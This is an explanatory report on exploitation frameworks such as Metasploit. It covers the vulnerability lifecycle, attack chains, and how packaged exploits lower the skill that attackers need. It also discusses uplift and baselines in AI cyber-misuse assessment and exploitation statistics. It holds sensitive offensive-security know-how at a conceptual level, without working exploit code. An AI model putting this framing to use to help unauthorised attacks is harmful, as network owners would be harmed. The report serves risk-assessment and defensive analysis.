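# Exploitation frameworks, the skill needed for cyberattacks, and the assessment of AI misuse risk

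## What an exploitation framework is

An exploitation framework is software that collects ready-made attacks on known software flaws and lets a user run them through one interface. The best-known example is Metasploit, a free, open-source project that the programmer H. D. Moore started in 2003 and that the security company Rapid7 has owned since 2009. Security professionals use frameworks to look for weaknesses in networks at the owners' request, but criminals and spies can use the same code to attack networks without permission.

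Exploitation frameworks have become relevant to AI because developers of AI models now try to judge how much their systems would help an attacker, which depends on what the attacker could already do. Frameworks are a large part of what an attacker can already get for free.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. Rapid7's *Glossary* counts both weak passwords and subtle errors in the handling of memory as vulnerabilities. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability.

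### The life of a vulnerability

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) divides the life of a vulnerability into seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. It draws on reports of break-ins between 1996 and 1999 that the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security incidents, had collected. One of its cases, a mail server program from the University of Washington, illustrates how a flaw moves from one state to the next.

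The programmers created the flaw by accident. They set aside a fixed amount of memory for the username, and a longer name overflowed into memory that the program used for other things. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the overflowing data can sometimes make the computer run their own instructions. Finding such a flaw takes expertise, because the finder has to know how a computer lays out memory and either read source code closely or feed the program malformed input and work out why it crashed. Some finders never tell anyone, so the date of first discovery is often unknowable.

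On 2 March 1997, David Sacerdote of the firm Secure Networks disclosed the flaw on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. This step takes no attack skill, though the discloser has to choose whether to tell the vendor alone, a small circle or everyone. Today someone would also do the clerical work of assigning the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that lets vendors, administrators and toolmakers confirm they are talking about the same flaw. The CVE list only began in 1999.

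Sacerdote's message included a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. Writing a patch requires a programmer who understands the product. Getting it onto other people's machines takes much longer than writing it, because careful organisations test it first, others delay installing it, and some never install it.

The next product is usually a proof of concept, exploit code that shows the flaw is real but may be unreliable or hard to adapt. Its writer needs much of the finder's understanding, but with a good public description doesn't have to find the flaw. In 2000, Arbaugh and colleagues rated the skill needed to exploit a new vulnerability as "moderate", but operating systems have since gained protections that make memory flaws considerably harder to exploit. The skill needed also varies a great deal by flaw. Another of their cases, a flaw in a web server program called phf,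 could be exploited with only a specially written web address.

Turning a proof of concept into a reliable exploit is separate, often tedious work. Code that works on the author's machine may crash a target that runs a different version of the program, or the same version in another language. Metasploit's developers grade their exploits for reliability on a seven-rank scale, which Rapid7's *The Modules Page* describes. Exploits in the top rank never crash the service they attack. Those one rank down either detect the target's version automatically or check it before acting. Exploits in the middle are otherwise dependable but work only on a specific version, which the user has to identify. Those near the bottom succeed less than half the time on common systems, so inclusion in a framework doesn't guarantee that an exploit works well.

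The last step is the module, one packaged exploit or function inside a framework. Someone who knows the framework rewrites the exploit to fit its conventions, and other developers review the result. A user who knows what software the target runs can then start the attack by filling in some settings. *Windows of Vulnerability* predates Metasploit, but its "scripting" state covers the same event. The paper uses the term for any simplification of the attack, even a written recipe, that lets people with little or no skill carry it out.

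Only the first three states have a fixed order. A patch for the mail server flaw was available on the day the flaw was disclosed, and the first known script appeared two months later, on 1 May 1997. A script for a second overflow in the same program appeared sooner. The program's maintainer announced on 10 July 1998 that a problem existed and linked to a fix, without giving details. Six days later an anonymous author posted the details and a working script, and the CERT advisory followed four days after that. A flaw tends to reach the death state years later, when too few vulnerable machines remain to matter or attackers lose interest.

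### What a framework standardises

A standalone exploit is a complete program with its own interface and its own built-in action to carry out after gaining access. Learning to run one therefore teaches a user little about running another. The main idea of a framework is to split such programs into parts and give each part a standard form.

Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* documentation describes four such parts. The exploit module gets into the target through one specific vulnerability. The payload is the code that runs after entry, for instance to open a channel for the attacker's commands. A table of named values holds the settings that every module reads, such as the target's address. A single console lets the user search for, configure and start every module in the same way.

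The most important feature of an exploitation framework is that it separates the exploit from the payload. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026) defines an exploit, for Metasploit's purposes, as a module that delivers a payload. The author of a new exploit can therefore use an existing payload, and an improvement to one payload benefits many exploits at once. In December 2025, for example, Metasploit released an exploit for React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web programming library, and a week later improved the payloads that the exploit uses.

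Fewer than half of Metasploit's modules are exploits. It currently lists 6,168 modules, including 2,629 exploits and 1,706 payloads. Another 1,327 are auxiliary modules, which do not deliver a payload, and about half of those are scanners that look for reachable or vulnerable machines. Another 431 are used after a break-in, mostly to collect information from the compromised machine. The small remainder includes 12 modules for getting past antivirus software.

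### Metasploit and the commercial products

Organisations hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they managed to do. Testers want working exploits so they can check whether an attack succeeds. A scanner can report that a server seems to run a vulnerable version, but that report may be wrong, or some other defence may block the attack.

Before frameworks existed, testers assembled their own tools. CSO Magazine (2003) described them watching the computer underground, downloading the latest tools and choosing one for each target. The article appeared five or six years after the two disclosures above, and one of its examples was an overflow attack on the University of Washington's mail server software, for use against older Linux machines. These tools had drawbacks for a paying client because nobody supported the code or vouched for what it did.

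Core Impact, from Core Security Technologies, was the first commercial exploitation framework. Huger (2002), in *Commercial Pen-testing tool*, announced it to a mailing list of penetration testers in April 2002. He recalled that when the list had last discussed such tools, the only commercially supported ones were vulnerability scanners. Huger, an executive at SecurityFocus who had tried Core Impact before its release, highlighted its supported exploit code, its record of everything the tester did, and the ability of another tester to reproduce the work. Core Security still promotes it on similar grounds on its *Penetration Testing Software* page, citing a library of professionally written exploits and step-by-step wizards. Immunity sold a comparable product, Canvas.

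Metasploit was free, unlike Core Impact and Canvas. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) quotes a survey of security tools in which Metasploit came fifth and was the only new tool in the top fifteen. The survey's author wrote that Core Impact and Canvas had already served "wealthy users on all sides of the ethical spectrum", and that Metasploit brought the same capability to the masses.

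Metasploit began very small. The counts below up to 2012 come from Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), and the last one comes from the project's current list.

| Date | Version | Exploit modules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2003 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 7 April 2004 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 27 March 2007 | 3.0 | 177 |
| 1 August 2011 | 4.0 | 716 |
| 7 December 2012 | 4.5 | 1,000 |
| Present list | 6.5 | 2,629 |

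The project gained about 2.4 exploits a week between 2007 and 2011, and about four a week in the sixteen months before December 2012, after Rapid7 had begun paying people to work on it full-time. Since then it has averaged a little over two a week. Volunteers have always done much of the work. In 2012 Rapid7 said it had contributed less than half of the exploits, and in 2025 the project added 139 new modules of all kinds and had 66 contributors, 41 of them new.

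Metasploit's stated purpose is still to help security teams verify vulnerabilities and manage their assessments. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (July 2026) reports 422 new modules in two years and an interface that lets AI applications search the framework and, if the operator allows it, run modules.

### The attack chain

Attackers usually break into a machine as a step toward another goal. The attack chain is the series of stages from choosing and studying a target to the final theft or damage, and security specialists describe it in two standard ways.

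The older model is the Cyber Kill Chain, which researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It has seven stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target. In weaponisation, they combine an exploit with a payload, and in delivery they get it to the victim, for example as an email attachment. In exploitation, the exploit runs. Installation gives the attacker a foothold that survives a restart, and command and control gives them a channel for sending instructions. In the last stage, actions on objectives, they carry out the goal of the attack. The researchers wrote for defenders, who can stop an attack by blocking any one stage.

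The other is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of what attackers do, drawn from observations of real attacks. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given point, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine on the same network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATT&CK covers the period after entry in far more detail than the Kill Chain, and attackers need not go through its tactics in a fixed order.

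MITRE also keeps revising it. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic of evading defences into two, one for hiding from a defence and one for disabling it (*Updates*, April 2026). The current version, 20, dates from 13 October 2026 and adds techniques that involve AI (*Updates*, October 2026). Counts of techniques from different years are therefore not directly comparable.

A framework covers many of these stages, though unevenly. Scanners are used for reconnaissance and exploit modules for exploitation. Payloads provide the command channel, and other modules help with later steps. Rapid7 has begun labelling Metasploit's modules with ATT&CK techniques, partly because users had trouble finding the right one among about 4,500 exploit, auxiliary and post-exploitation modules.

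### Low-skill actors, uplift and baseline

A low-skill actor is an attacker who can run tools made by others but cannot find flaws or write exploits. Security writers have long called such people "script kiddies", and Arbaugh and colleagues defined them by their dependence on more knowledgeable attackers to automate the work. The phf flaw, for example, let an attacker run any command on the web server, but the first script to circulate only fetched the password file. In most incidents that victims reported, the intruder did nothing more than fetch that file. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign that many intruders ran the script without understanding it.

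The definition depends on what a person can do, regardless of how much harm they intend, how much money they have or whom they work for. It describes one end of a range of skill, and published AI policies set their thresholds at different points in that range. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, collects these thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Microsoft's refer to "low-skilled" and "low-to-medium skilled" actors. Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled" actor with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, who could probably do much that a script kiddie could not.

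Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI system, compared with the same attacker without it. The attacker might reach more targets, reach harder targets, or spend less time and money on each one. The baseline is what the attacker could already do with existing tools, and uplift is undefined without it. Suppose an attacker with Metasploit and a search engine gets into 10 of 100 test networks, and adding an AI system raises that to 14. The uplift is four networks. An assessor who assumed that the attacker would otherwise have no tools would attribute all 14 to the AI system.

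AI developers accept in principle that uplift should be measured against existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes an uplift study as a controlled trial that compares people using AI with people using existing tools or other resources, such as search engines. Amazon's threshold counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The Forum concedes that its members have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means, so each developer decides for itself how large the difference has to be.

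## How packaging removes the need for skill

The baseline is high mainly because an exploit is hard to write but very easy to copy. Writing it and making it reliable takes the same amount of work whether one person or a million people use it. Once the exploit is in a free framework, the next user only has to download it.

In *Class Breaks* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts mechanical locks with electronic hotel locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock doesn't guarantee success with another of the same design. But one person who finds a flaw in the design of an electronic lock can write software that makes a key for every door, and if they publish it, anyone can open the doors.

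Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth to someone who wants money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Suppose, as an invented example, that the exploit costs $50,000 to produce and each victim yields $100. The developer breaks even at 500 victims, while someone who gets the exploit for free profits from the first, ignoring running costs. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers who bear the fixed cost concentrate on popular software. Free copies remove that cost for those who receive them, which makes obscure software worth attacking too.

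Criminal sellers spread the cost in a similar way. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that exploits in exploit kits, which bundle many exploits into one product, cost far less each than those in other kinds of package. The paper suggests the lower prices may bring in "wannabe-criminals".

### From tacit knowledge to settings

Much of what an exploit writer knows is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. They may have found by trial and error that two versions of a program arrange memory differently, or that a certain input crashes the service before the attack can finish. A module stores these findings as a version check, a set of values for each version and sensible defaults, so the user has only a few settings to fill in.

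Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, see little technical sophistication in the work of criminal toolmakers, but credit them with hiding the details of an exploit well enough that buyers with little skill can use it.

The user doesn't learn what the module's author knew, and may be stuck when the module fails. Buyers of early criminal tools were often in this position. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that the tools were so hard to use that a second market developed to help customers configure and operate them. Toolmakers then found it more profitable to sell access and support together as a service.

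In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argues that skill and ability were synonymous for most of human history and that computers have separated them. A low-skill actor with a good module can break into a machine.

### What a framework removes and what it leaves

A framework removes the need to find a flaw if the target's software has a known one. This condition is fairly easy to meet. Collier and Clayton write that criminal gangs, professional testers and even state-backed groups almost always work from a list of known exploits. In 2015, teenagers stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk using a type of attack that had been known since before they were born.

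Packaging also removes the need to write the exploit and much of the work of making it reliable, although Metasploit's rankings show that reliability varies between modules. The effect of packaging on the skill needed for the later stages of an attack is more mixed.

The attacker still has to choose targets. A scanner can show which machines look vulnerable, but not which are worth attacking. Choosing doesn't always take much skill. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) gives the example of the 2016 theft of data from Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 working logins. They listed the organisations they could now log in to, sorted the list by website popularity, and started at the top, with Uber.

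Unusual systems are harder to attack. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) separates "commodified" attacks, which come ready-made, from "tailored" ones. For a tailored attack, the attacker may have to modify an exploit to fit the target's environment, or build a new one if nothing in their collection matches. The paper also notes that tailored attacks are much rarer. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can skip a difficult target and try another, so the skill to adapt or build exploits matters mainly to attackers who want a particular victim.

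Moving through a network after the first break-in depends heavily on judgement. Metasploit has hundreds of modules for this stage, but someone has to decide which machine to try next and how to interpret the information the modules return. Collier and Clayton attribute success at this stage to practical experience and "a wealth of tacit knowledge", which they regard as a different kind of expertise from exploit writing. They say that people who research vulnerabilities rarely use their own attacks.

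Packaging can make it harder to avoid detection, because attackers who reuse the same material leave the same traces. Hughes and colleagues note that defenders look for these patterns. Metasploit has few modules for getting past antivirus software, and they address only part of this problem.

Frameworks like Metasploit give almost no help with making money. Some criminal services do, but not with every step. In "ransomware as a service", a supplier provides software that locks up a victim's files, along with a control panel and storage for stolen data. According to Collier and Clayton, the buyer still has to get the software onto the victim's machines, set the ransom, and collect and launder the payment. Victims also have to be able to pay, and many found buying and sending Bitcoin so difficult that gangs set up customer service to help them.

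### A threshold model

The effect of packaging on the number of possible attackers depends on which stages remain hard. Let the attack chain have n stages, and let s1 to sn be the skill that each stage requires, all on one scale. An attacker working alone has to complete every stage, so the whole attack requires the skill of the hardest one:

required skill = max(s1, s2, …, sn)

Packaging a stage of an attack in a tool lowers that stage's skill score to the level needed to run the tool. The skill required for the whole attack then falls only to the level of the next-hardest stage.

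The figures in this example are invented. An attack requires a skill level of 9 to find the flaw, 8 to write the exploit, 6 to move inside the network and 5 to cash out, while running a ready-made tool requires a level of 2. If 100 people have a skill level of at least 9, and the number of capable people rises tenfold for every two points by which the required level R falls, then the number of capable people is 100 × 10^((9 − R)/2).

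| Stages that others have packaged | Hardest remaining stage | Required skill | Capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Finding the flaw | 9 | 100 |
| Finding | Writing the exploit | 8 | about 320 |
| Finding and writing | Moving inside the network | 6 | about 3,200 |
| Finding, writing and cashing out | Moving inside the network | 6 | about 3,200 |
| Finding, writing and moving | Cashing out | 5 | 10,000 |
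| All four | Running the tools | 2 | about 320,000 |

The second row corresponds to a detailed public description of a flaw, and the third to a module. Together, disclosure and packaging increase the number of capable people about 32-fold, and most of the increase comes from the module.

The effect of a new tool depends on which other tools exist. A tool for cashing out does not increase the number of capable people while moving inside the network still requires a skill level of 6. If someone has already packaged that stage, the same tool multiplies that number by a further 32.

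The totals depend heavily on how skill is distributed. If it took four points instead of two to raise the number of capable people tenfold, the module would increase that number less than sixfold.

The result also depends on the attacker's goal, because a simpler goal needs fewer stages. Someone who only wants to deface a website can stop after the break-in, so for them the module lowers the required skill from 9 to 2. The intruders who used the phf script to fetch a password file also stopped there.

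Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, depended by contrast on knowledge that was expensive to gather and that a packaged exploit would not have supplied. Rebecca Slayton's 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that attackers who want a precise physical effect must understand the machinery as well as the computers that control it. Engineers pass much of that knowledge to one another without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

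One weakness of the threshold model is that it treats every stage as pass or fail. In reality a weak attacker sometimes succeeds, and an attacker with many targets only needs to succeed occasionally. Suppose someone has a 10% chance at each of the first two stages and a 50% chance at each of the last two. If the chances are independent, they succeed against one target in 400. Packaging the first two stages perfectly raises that to one in four. Making cashing out certain would double their successes even before anyone packaged the harder stages, but under the threshold model it would make no difference. The model suits attacks on one well-defended organisation better than attacks on thousands of careless ones. Collier and Clayton describe the second kind as a reliable criminal business, in which attackers run a few exploits against a large number of targets and some percentage will be vulnerable.

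### Buying the missing stages

Lusthaus (2025) describes a cybercrime industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers and street criminals who meet in online marketplaces, many of whom work in groups that resemble firms. At each stage of an attack, someone who can buy or hire help needs either the skill to do the work or the skill to find a supplier and use what they provide, whichever is lower. The whole attack then requires as much skill as its most demanding stage. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, describe this as replacing technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy".

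Some stages of a cyberattack can be bought for very little money. Genesis Market sold access to the online accounts of people whose computers were already infected, so buyers did not have to break in themselves. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found that 91% of prices on the market were between 1 and 20 US dollars.

Van Wegberg and colleagues tested how far this packaging goes by classifying listings posted on eight anonymous marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. They found something for sale at most stages of cybercrime, but usually only for narrow needs. The malware listings, for example, were mostly ransomware. Sales were also uneven. Buyers left 236,566 pieces of feedback on cash-out listings and 1,335 on exploits, and each piece of feedback implies at least one sale.

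The sales figures are not enough to show that cashing out is the bottleneck and exploits are not. Much of the cash-out category consisted of stolen or computer-generated card details, which are of little use to someone who has broken into a company and needs to launder a ransom. Exploits may also have sold poorly because so many were free elsewhere. Another reason, according to the paper's economic theory, is that anonymous markets suit standard goods that any seller could supply, while customised work needs trust and tends to move to smaller, invitation-only markets. The paper concludes that bottlenecks remain in outsourcing critical parts of the criminal business.

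*Entanglement* (2022) suggests a competing explanation for the thin supply: many of the jobs require IT expertise but not secrecy, so criminals may not need to look for help on criminal markets. If so, counts of underground listings understate how much skill an attacker can hire.

### Skill is not one number

The model puts every stage on a single scale of skill, but someone who can find a flaw may not be able to launder money. The roles that Collier and Clayton describe call for different talents. Vulnerability researchers need deep knowledge of computer systems, intruders need practical experience, toolmakers compete on ease of use and marketing, and the people who run the crimes need to be good at business.

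A more realistic version scores each attacker's skill separately for each stage and requires them to be skilled enough at every stage. Far fewer people then qualify to work alone, and a packaged exploit mainly helps those who already have the other skills. An experienced fraudster who can't program gains a great deal from it, while a teenager who also can't launder money may gain only the ability to break in.

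Collier and Clayton argue that technical skill rarely determines whether a criminal business succeeds. One of their examples is a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who set up a fake gift-voucher website and bought Google adverts to put it above the real one. Police found that his 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. The fraud needed no exploit, but the police still called it "sophisticated". Collier and Clayton argue that victims, police and security companies all have reasons to exaggerate how clever an attack was, so public accounts may overstate the skill that attackers needed.

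### Motive, time and the risk of arrest

Most people who could carry out an attack never do, but packaging can still increase the number of attackers by increasing the number of capable people. If one capable person in a thousand is willing to attack, 32 times as many capable people means 32 times as many attackers. The ratio changes only if the newcomers are more or less willing than the experts were.

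Schneier thinks people who download the ability to attack are more willing to use it than people who trained for it. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to blow up bridges, but they rarely do, which he attributes to the moral code they absorb during long training. Someone who downloads the ability skips that training. This is plausible, but it is an analogy without data, and doctors and engineers may also hold back because they have careers to lose.

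Fear of arrest may have a similar effect. *The Professionalization of the Hacker Industry* (2022) describes a division of labour in which people with less technical skill and "a greater appetite for legal risk" carry out the attacks. On this account, packaging lets cautious experts supply customers who are more willing to take that risk, so attacks can increase even if nobody becomes more willing to break the law.

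Attackers are also limited by time. The two Uber attackers had used only one other login from their collection when they were arrested. Sanabria concludes there are more easy targets than attackers to exploit them. This supports the worry about packaging, since newcomers wouldn't have to compete for victims, but it also shows that the Uber attackers lacked time rather than access.

A lack of capital can also limit cybercrime. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, analyses cybercrimes as start-up businesses and distinguishes the barriers to entry from the factors that stop a crime from growing. A packaged exploit lowers a barrier to entry, but it doesn't supply capital. A post about the paper on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper notes that criminals can't raise venture capital and must invest from their profits.

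AI coding assistants provide a rough test of whether the need to write code holds criminals back. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 threads related to AI from cybercrime forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended the sample to July 2026. Skilled users saved time on routine programming, but beginners got little from the assistants compared with the pre-made scripts they already had. Hughes and colleagues conclude that coding was not what limited criminals' growth and success.

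The threshold model predicts this result wherever ready-made scripts had already removed the need to code, because making an already packaged stage easier doesn't lower the maximum. But the forums were open to anyone, and the paper acknowledges that closed groups may behave differently. Much of the AI use it found was in fraud, spam and other small money-making schemes, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who break into company networks.

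## What happens to attacks after exploit code is published

If packaging matters, attacks on a flaw should become more common once someone publishes an exploit for it. Security companies' sensors on customer networks record attempts to exploit known flaws, and researchers have compared these records with lists of public exploit code. Attackers are much more likely to exploit flaws that have public code, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the code causes.

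Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, volume 7 (2021), covers 59,695 CVEs published between 2017 and 2020. Kenna sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. It commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, to do the analysis. Kenna supplied patching records from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, a maker of network security devices, and several other sources provided the exploitation data.

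In the study, "exploit code" includes both rough proofs of concept and fully working exploits, and "exploitation" mostly means that a sensor detected an attempt. The attempt may have failed, and the target may not have been running the vulnerable software.

### Flaws with and without public code

Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the CVEs, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. The chance of exploitation follows from these shares:

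with code: 1.3 / 6.5 = 20%

without code: (3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) = 2.4 / 93.5 ≈ 2.6%

Flaws with public code were therefore nearly eight times as likely to be exploited. Kenna's shares for an older set of CVEs give a similar ratio.

| | 1999–2017 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs | 94,077 | 59,695 |
| With public exploit code | 22.4% | 6.5% |
| Exploited in the wild | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Both | 1.2% | 1.3% |
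| Chance of exploitation with code | 5.4% | 20% |
| Chance of exploitation without code | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Ratio | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Exploited flaws that have public code | 67% | 35% |

The ratio rose only slightly, although the shares used to calculate it changed a lot. Kenna attributes the changes partly to a 2017 reform that greatly increased the number of CVEs and partly to the new sources of exploitation data it added. The rise in the ratio means little because the published shares are rounded, so the true ratio for the older set could be anywhere from about 5.7 to 8.7.

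Attacks don't require public exploit code. In the later period, about two-thirds of exploited flaws had no public code that Kenna knew of. Attackers may have written or bought their own exploits, and some flaws, like the one in phf, can be exploited without code.

The difference in the volume of attacks is larger. Exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. The difference in activity was nearly 30-fold for flaws that let an attacker run their own programs on a remote machine, which usually require code to exploit. A third of exploited flaws had public code, and they accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the activity that sensors detected.

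This pattern would appear if many low-skill actors ran the same tool or if a single criminal group scanned the whole internet with it, because sensors count attempts rather than people.

Most exploited flaws attract very little activity. Volume 6 of *Prioritization to Prediction* (2020) followed 473 exploited CVEs from 2019 and found that fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks on a typical CVE. Attacks on about 6% of the CVEs reached at least one organisation in 100. A few heavily attacked flaws can therefore dominate an average such as the 15-fold figure. The sixfold difference in organisations is probably less sensitive to such outliers, because in volume 7 the whole distribution is higher for flaws with public exploit code than for those without.

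### Code released before the patch

Volume 6 also found that exploitation came 47 days earlier, on average, when someone published exploit code before the vendor released a patch. In volume 7 the average gap grew to 98 days, with a median of 90. Cyentia's analysts warned readers not to dwell on the exact number, because the two groups diverge over time and a longer study therefore produces a larger gap.

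All the flaws in this comparison have public code, so it measures the effect of releasing code early rather than the effect of releasing it at all. The analysts also counted days from the release of the patch, which makes exploitation look earlier when the vendor is slow. Suppose attackers begin exploiting two flaws 100 days after disclosure, and one vendor released a patch on the day of disclosure while the other took 90 days. Exploitation appears to come 90 days earlier for the second flaw, although the attackers behaved identically. Code is more likely to precede the patch when the vendor is slow, so some of the 98 days may reflect slow vendors.

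Kenna Security considered three explanations for the gap.

Kenna rejected the explanation that early exploit code makes defenders act sooner by persuading them that a flaw is serious. The analysts compared how quickly organisations fixed each group of flaws, counting from the publication of the CVE. Over the first year, fixes took an average of 63 days when code came first and 53 days when the patch came first.

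**Early code makes attacks easier to detect.** Most sensors recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern that someone has to write, and a public exploit makes the signature easier to write. Attacks might then appear to start earlier only because sensors notice them earlier. If so, detections should jump as soon as a signature is installed. For 17% of CVEs, the first detection came on the signature's first day. Kenna played this down because activity on that day made up less than 0.2% of all detected activity.

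The second figure is weak evidence against the explanation. If activity were spread evenly over the study's two years, only 0.14% would fall on any one day, so a low first-day share is consistent with attacks that had been under way for months. Signatures tended to arrive later when exploit code was published before the patch, which is a better argument against the explanation.

**Early code helps attackers.** Here the analysts switched to comparing flaws with and without public code, and cited the 15-fold and sixfold differences. They concluded that they could not reject this explanation and called the support for it "very compelling". The study's summary goes further, claiming to have ruled out every other hypothesis. But volume 6 had listed confounding factors as still to be addressed, and volume 7 does little about them beyond giving a separate result for flaws that allow remote code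 execution.

In the second half of the study, Kenna compared software vendors by plotting the share of each vendor's flaws that had public code against the share that attackers exploited. It described the relationship as "fairly loose". Attackers exploited a far larger share of Adobe's flaws than its amount of public code would suggest. Apple, which had the second-highest share of flaws with public code, also departed from the trend.

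The time customers took to install fixes varied much more between vendors than the pace of exploitation did. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft software, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Kenna attributed the smaller variation in exploitation to attackers who scan the internet for any weakness they can find. Slow patching keeps public exploit code useful for longer, because a module for a two-year-old flaw still works on every unpatched machine.

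### Framework modules and loose proofs of concept

Kenna's figures combine Metasploit modules with code that someone posted once and never tested again. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public service that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each CVE, makes it possible to separate the two. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) described the original version, which predicted exploitation in the first twelve months after disclosure. Since version 2, the system has predicted whether sensors will detect exploitation in the next 30 days.

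For version 3 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found public exploit code for 24,133 of 192,035 CVEs. Most of it was in Exploit-DB, a public archive, and some was on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 1,905 CVEs, or about 8% of those with code, had a Metasploit module. The gap widened in 2022, when GitHub gained 1,591 exploits and Metasploit gained 94.

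The researchers then looked for exploitation in the 30 days after 1 December 2022. Sensors detected exploitation of 60.5% of the CVEs with a Metasploit module. These made up 14.9% of all CVEs exploited in that period, which implies a total of about 7,700 exploited CVEs. That puts the rate among CVEs without a module at about 3.5%, so CVEs with a module were roughly 17 times as likely to be exploited.

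Kenna's rate for public code in general was 20% over a much longer period. The sensors differed, but a module appears to be a much stronger sign of exploitation than code published outside a framework. It was also a stronger sign than a listing in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Sensors detected exploitation of 53.2% of the CVEs in that catalogue during the same 30 days.

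Part of the reason may be that a module is easier to use. But Metasploit's developers add few exploits and presumably choose flaws that are worth attacking. Penetration testers also use these modules, and sensors can't reliably distinguish a test from a criminal attack. Jacobs and colleagues believe that harmless activity is a small part of the total, though they have no reliable way to estimate it. It could well be a larger part for flaws that have Metasploit modules than for others.

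Garrity (2024), in *Weaponized Vulnerabilities Deserve a Seat at The Prioritization Table*, compared Metasploit's modules with a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by his employer, the security company VulnCheck. He found that 26% of the modules matched an entry, much lower than the EPSS figure, mainly because the catalogue relies on published evidence of attacks while EPSS counts every attempt that its sensors detect. The share was 56% for flaws with CVE numbers from 2020 to 2024 and 19% for older ones. Garrity suspects that attackers exploited many of the older flaws too, but that the evidence is harder to find.

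He also checked whether the modules or the attacks came first. Of 665 modules for exploited flaws, 443 were available on or before the date of the earliest evidence of exploitation in the catalogue. The other third appeared after attacks had begun, so they can't have caused the first attacks, though they may have helped later attackers.

Exploits that criminals package for sale are similarly strongly linked to attacks. In the Russian criminal market covered by *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, attackers went on to exploit 93% of the critical vulnerabilities on sale and 62% of the others. Exploits that buyers discussed more were more likely to appear in real attacks. *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay*, by Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues, summarises work by Allodi and Massacci, who compared standard severity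 scores with the contents of exploit kits and other databases. They found that the scores on their own did not separate the flaws that attackers exploit from the ones they ignore.

### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Public exploit code usually appears quickly or not at all. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found that 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. Where code existed, the median delay was two days, but a minority of exploits took much longer and raised the mean to 91 days.

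Feutrill and colleagues report that the median delay fell from 296 days for flaws disclosed in 2005 to six days for those disclosed in 2018. Some of this fall is an artefact of their data ending in July 2018, which meant they could count an exploit for a flaw disclosed that year only if it appeared within about six months.

The delay before attackers exploit a flaw is harder to measure. VulnCheck records the date of the first evidence of exploitation for each flaw in its catalogue and compares it with the date of the CVE. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 884 flaws that entered the catalogue in 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers the next 495.

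| Delay from CVE publication to first evidence | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Median | 120 days | 80 days |

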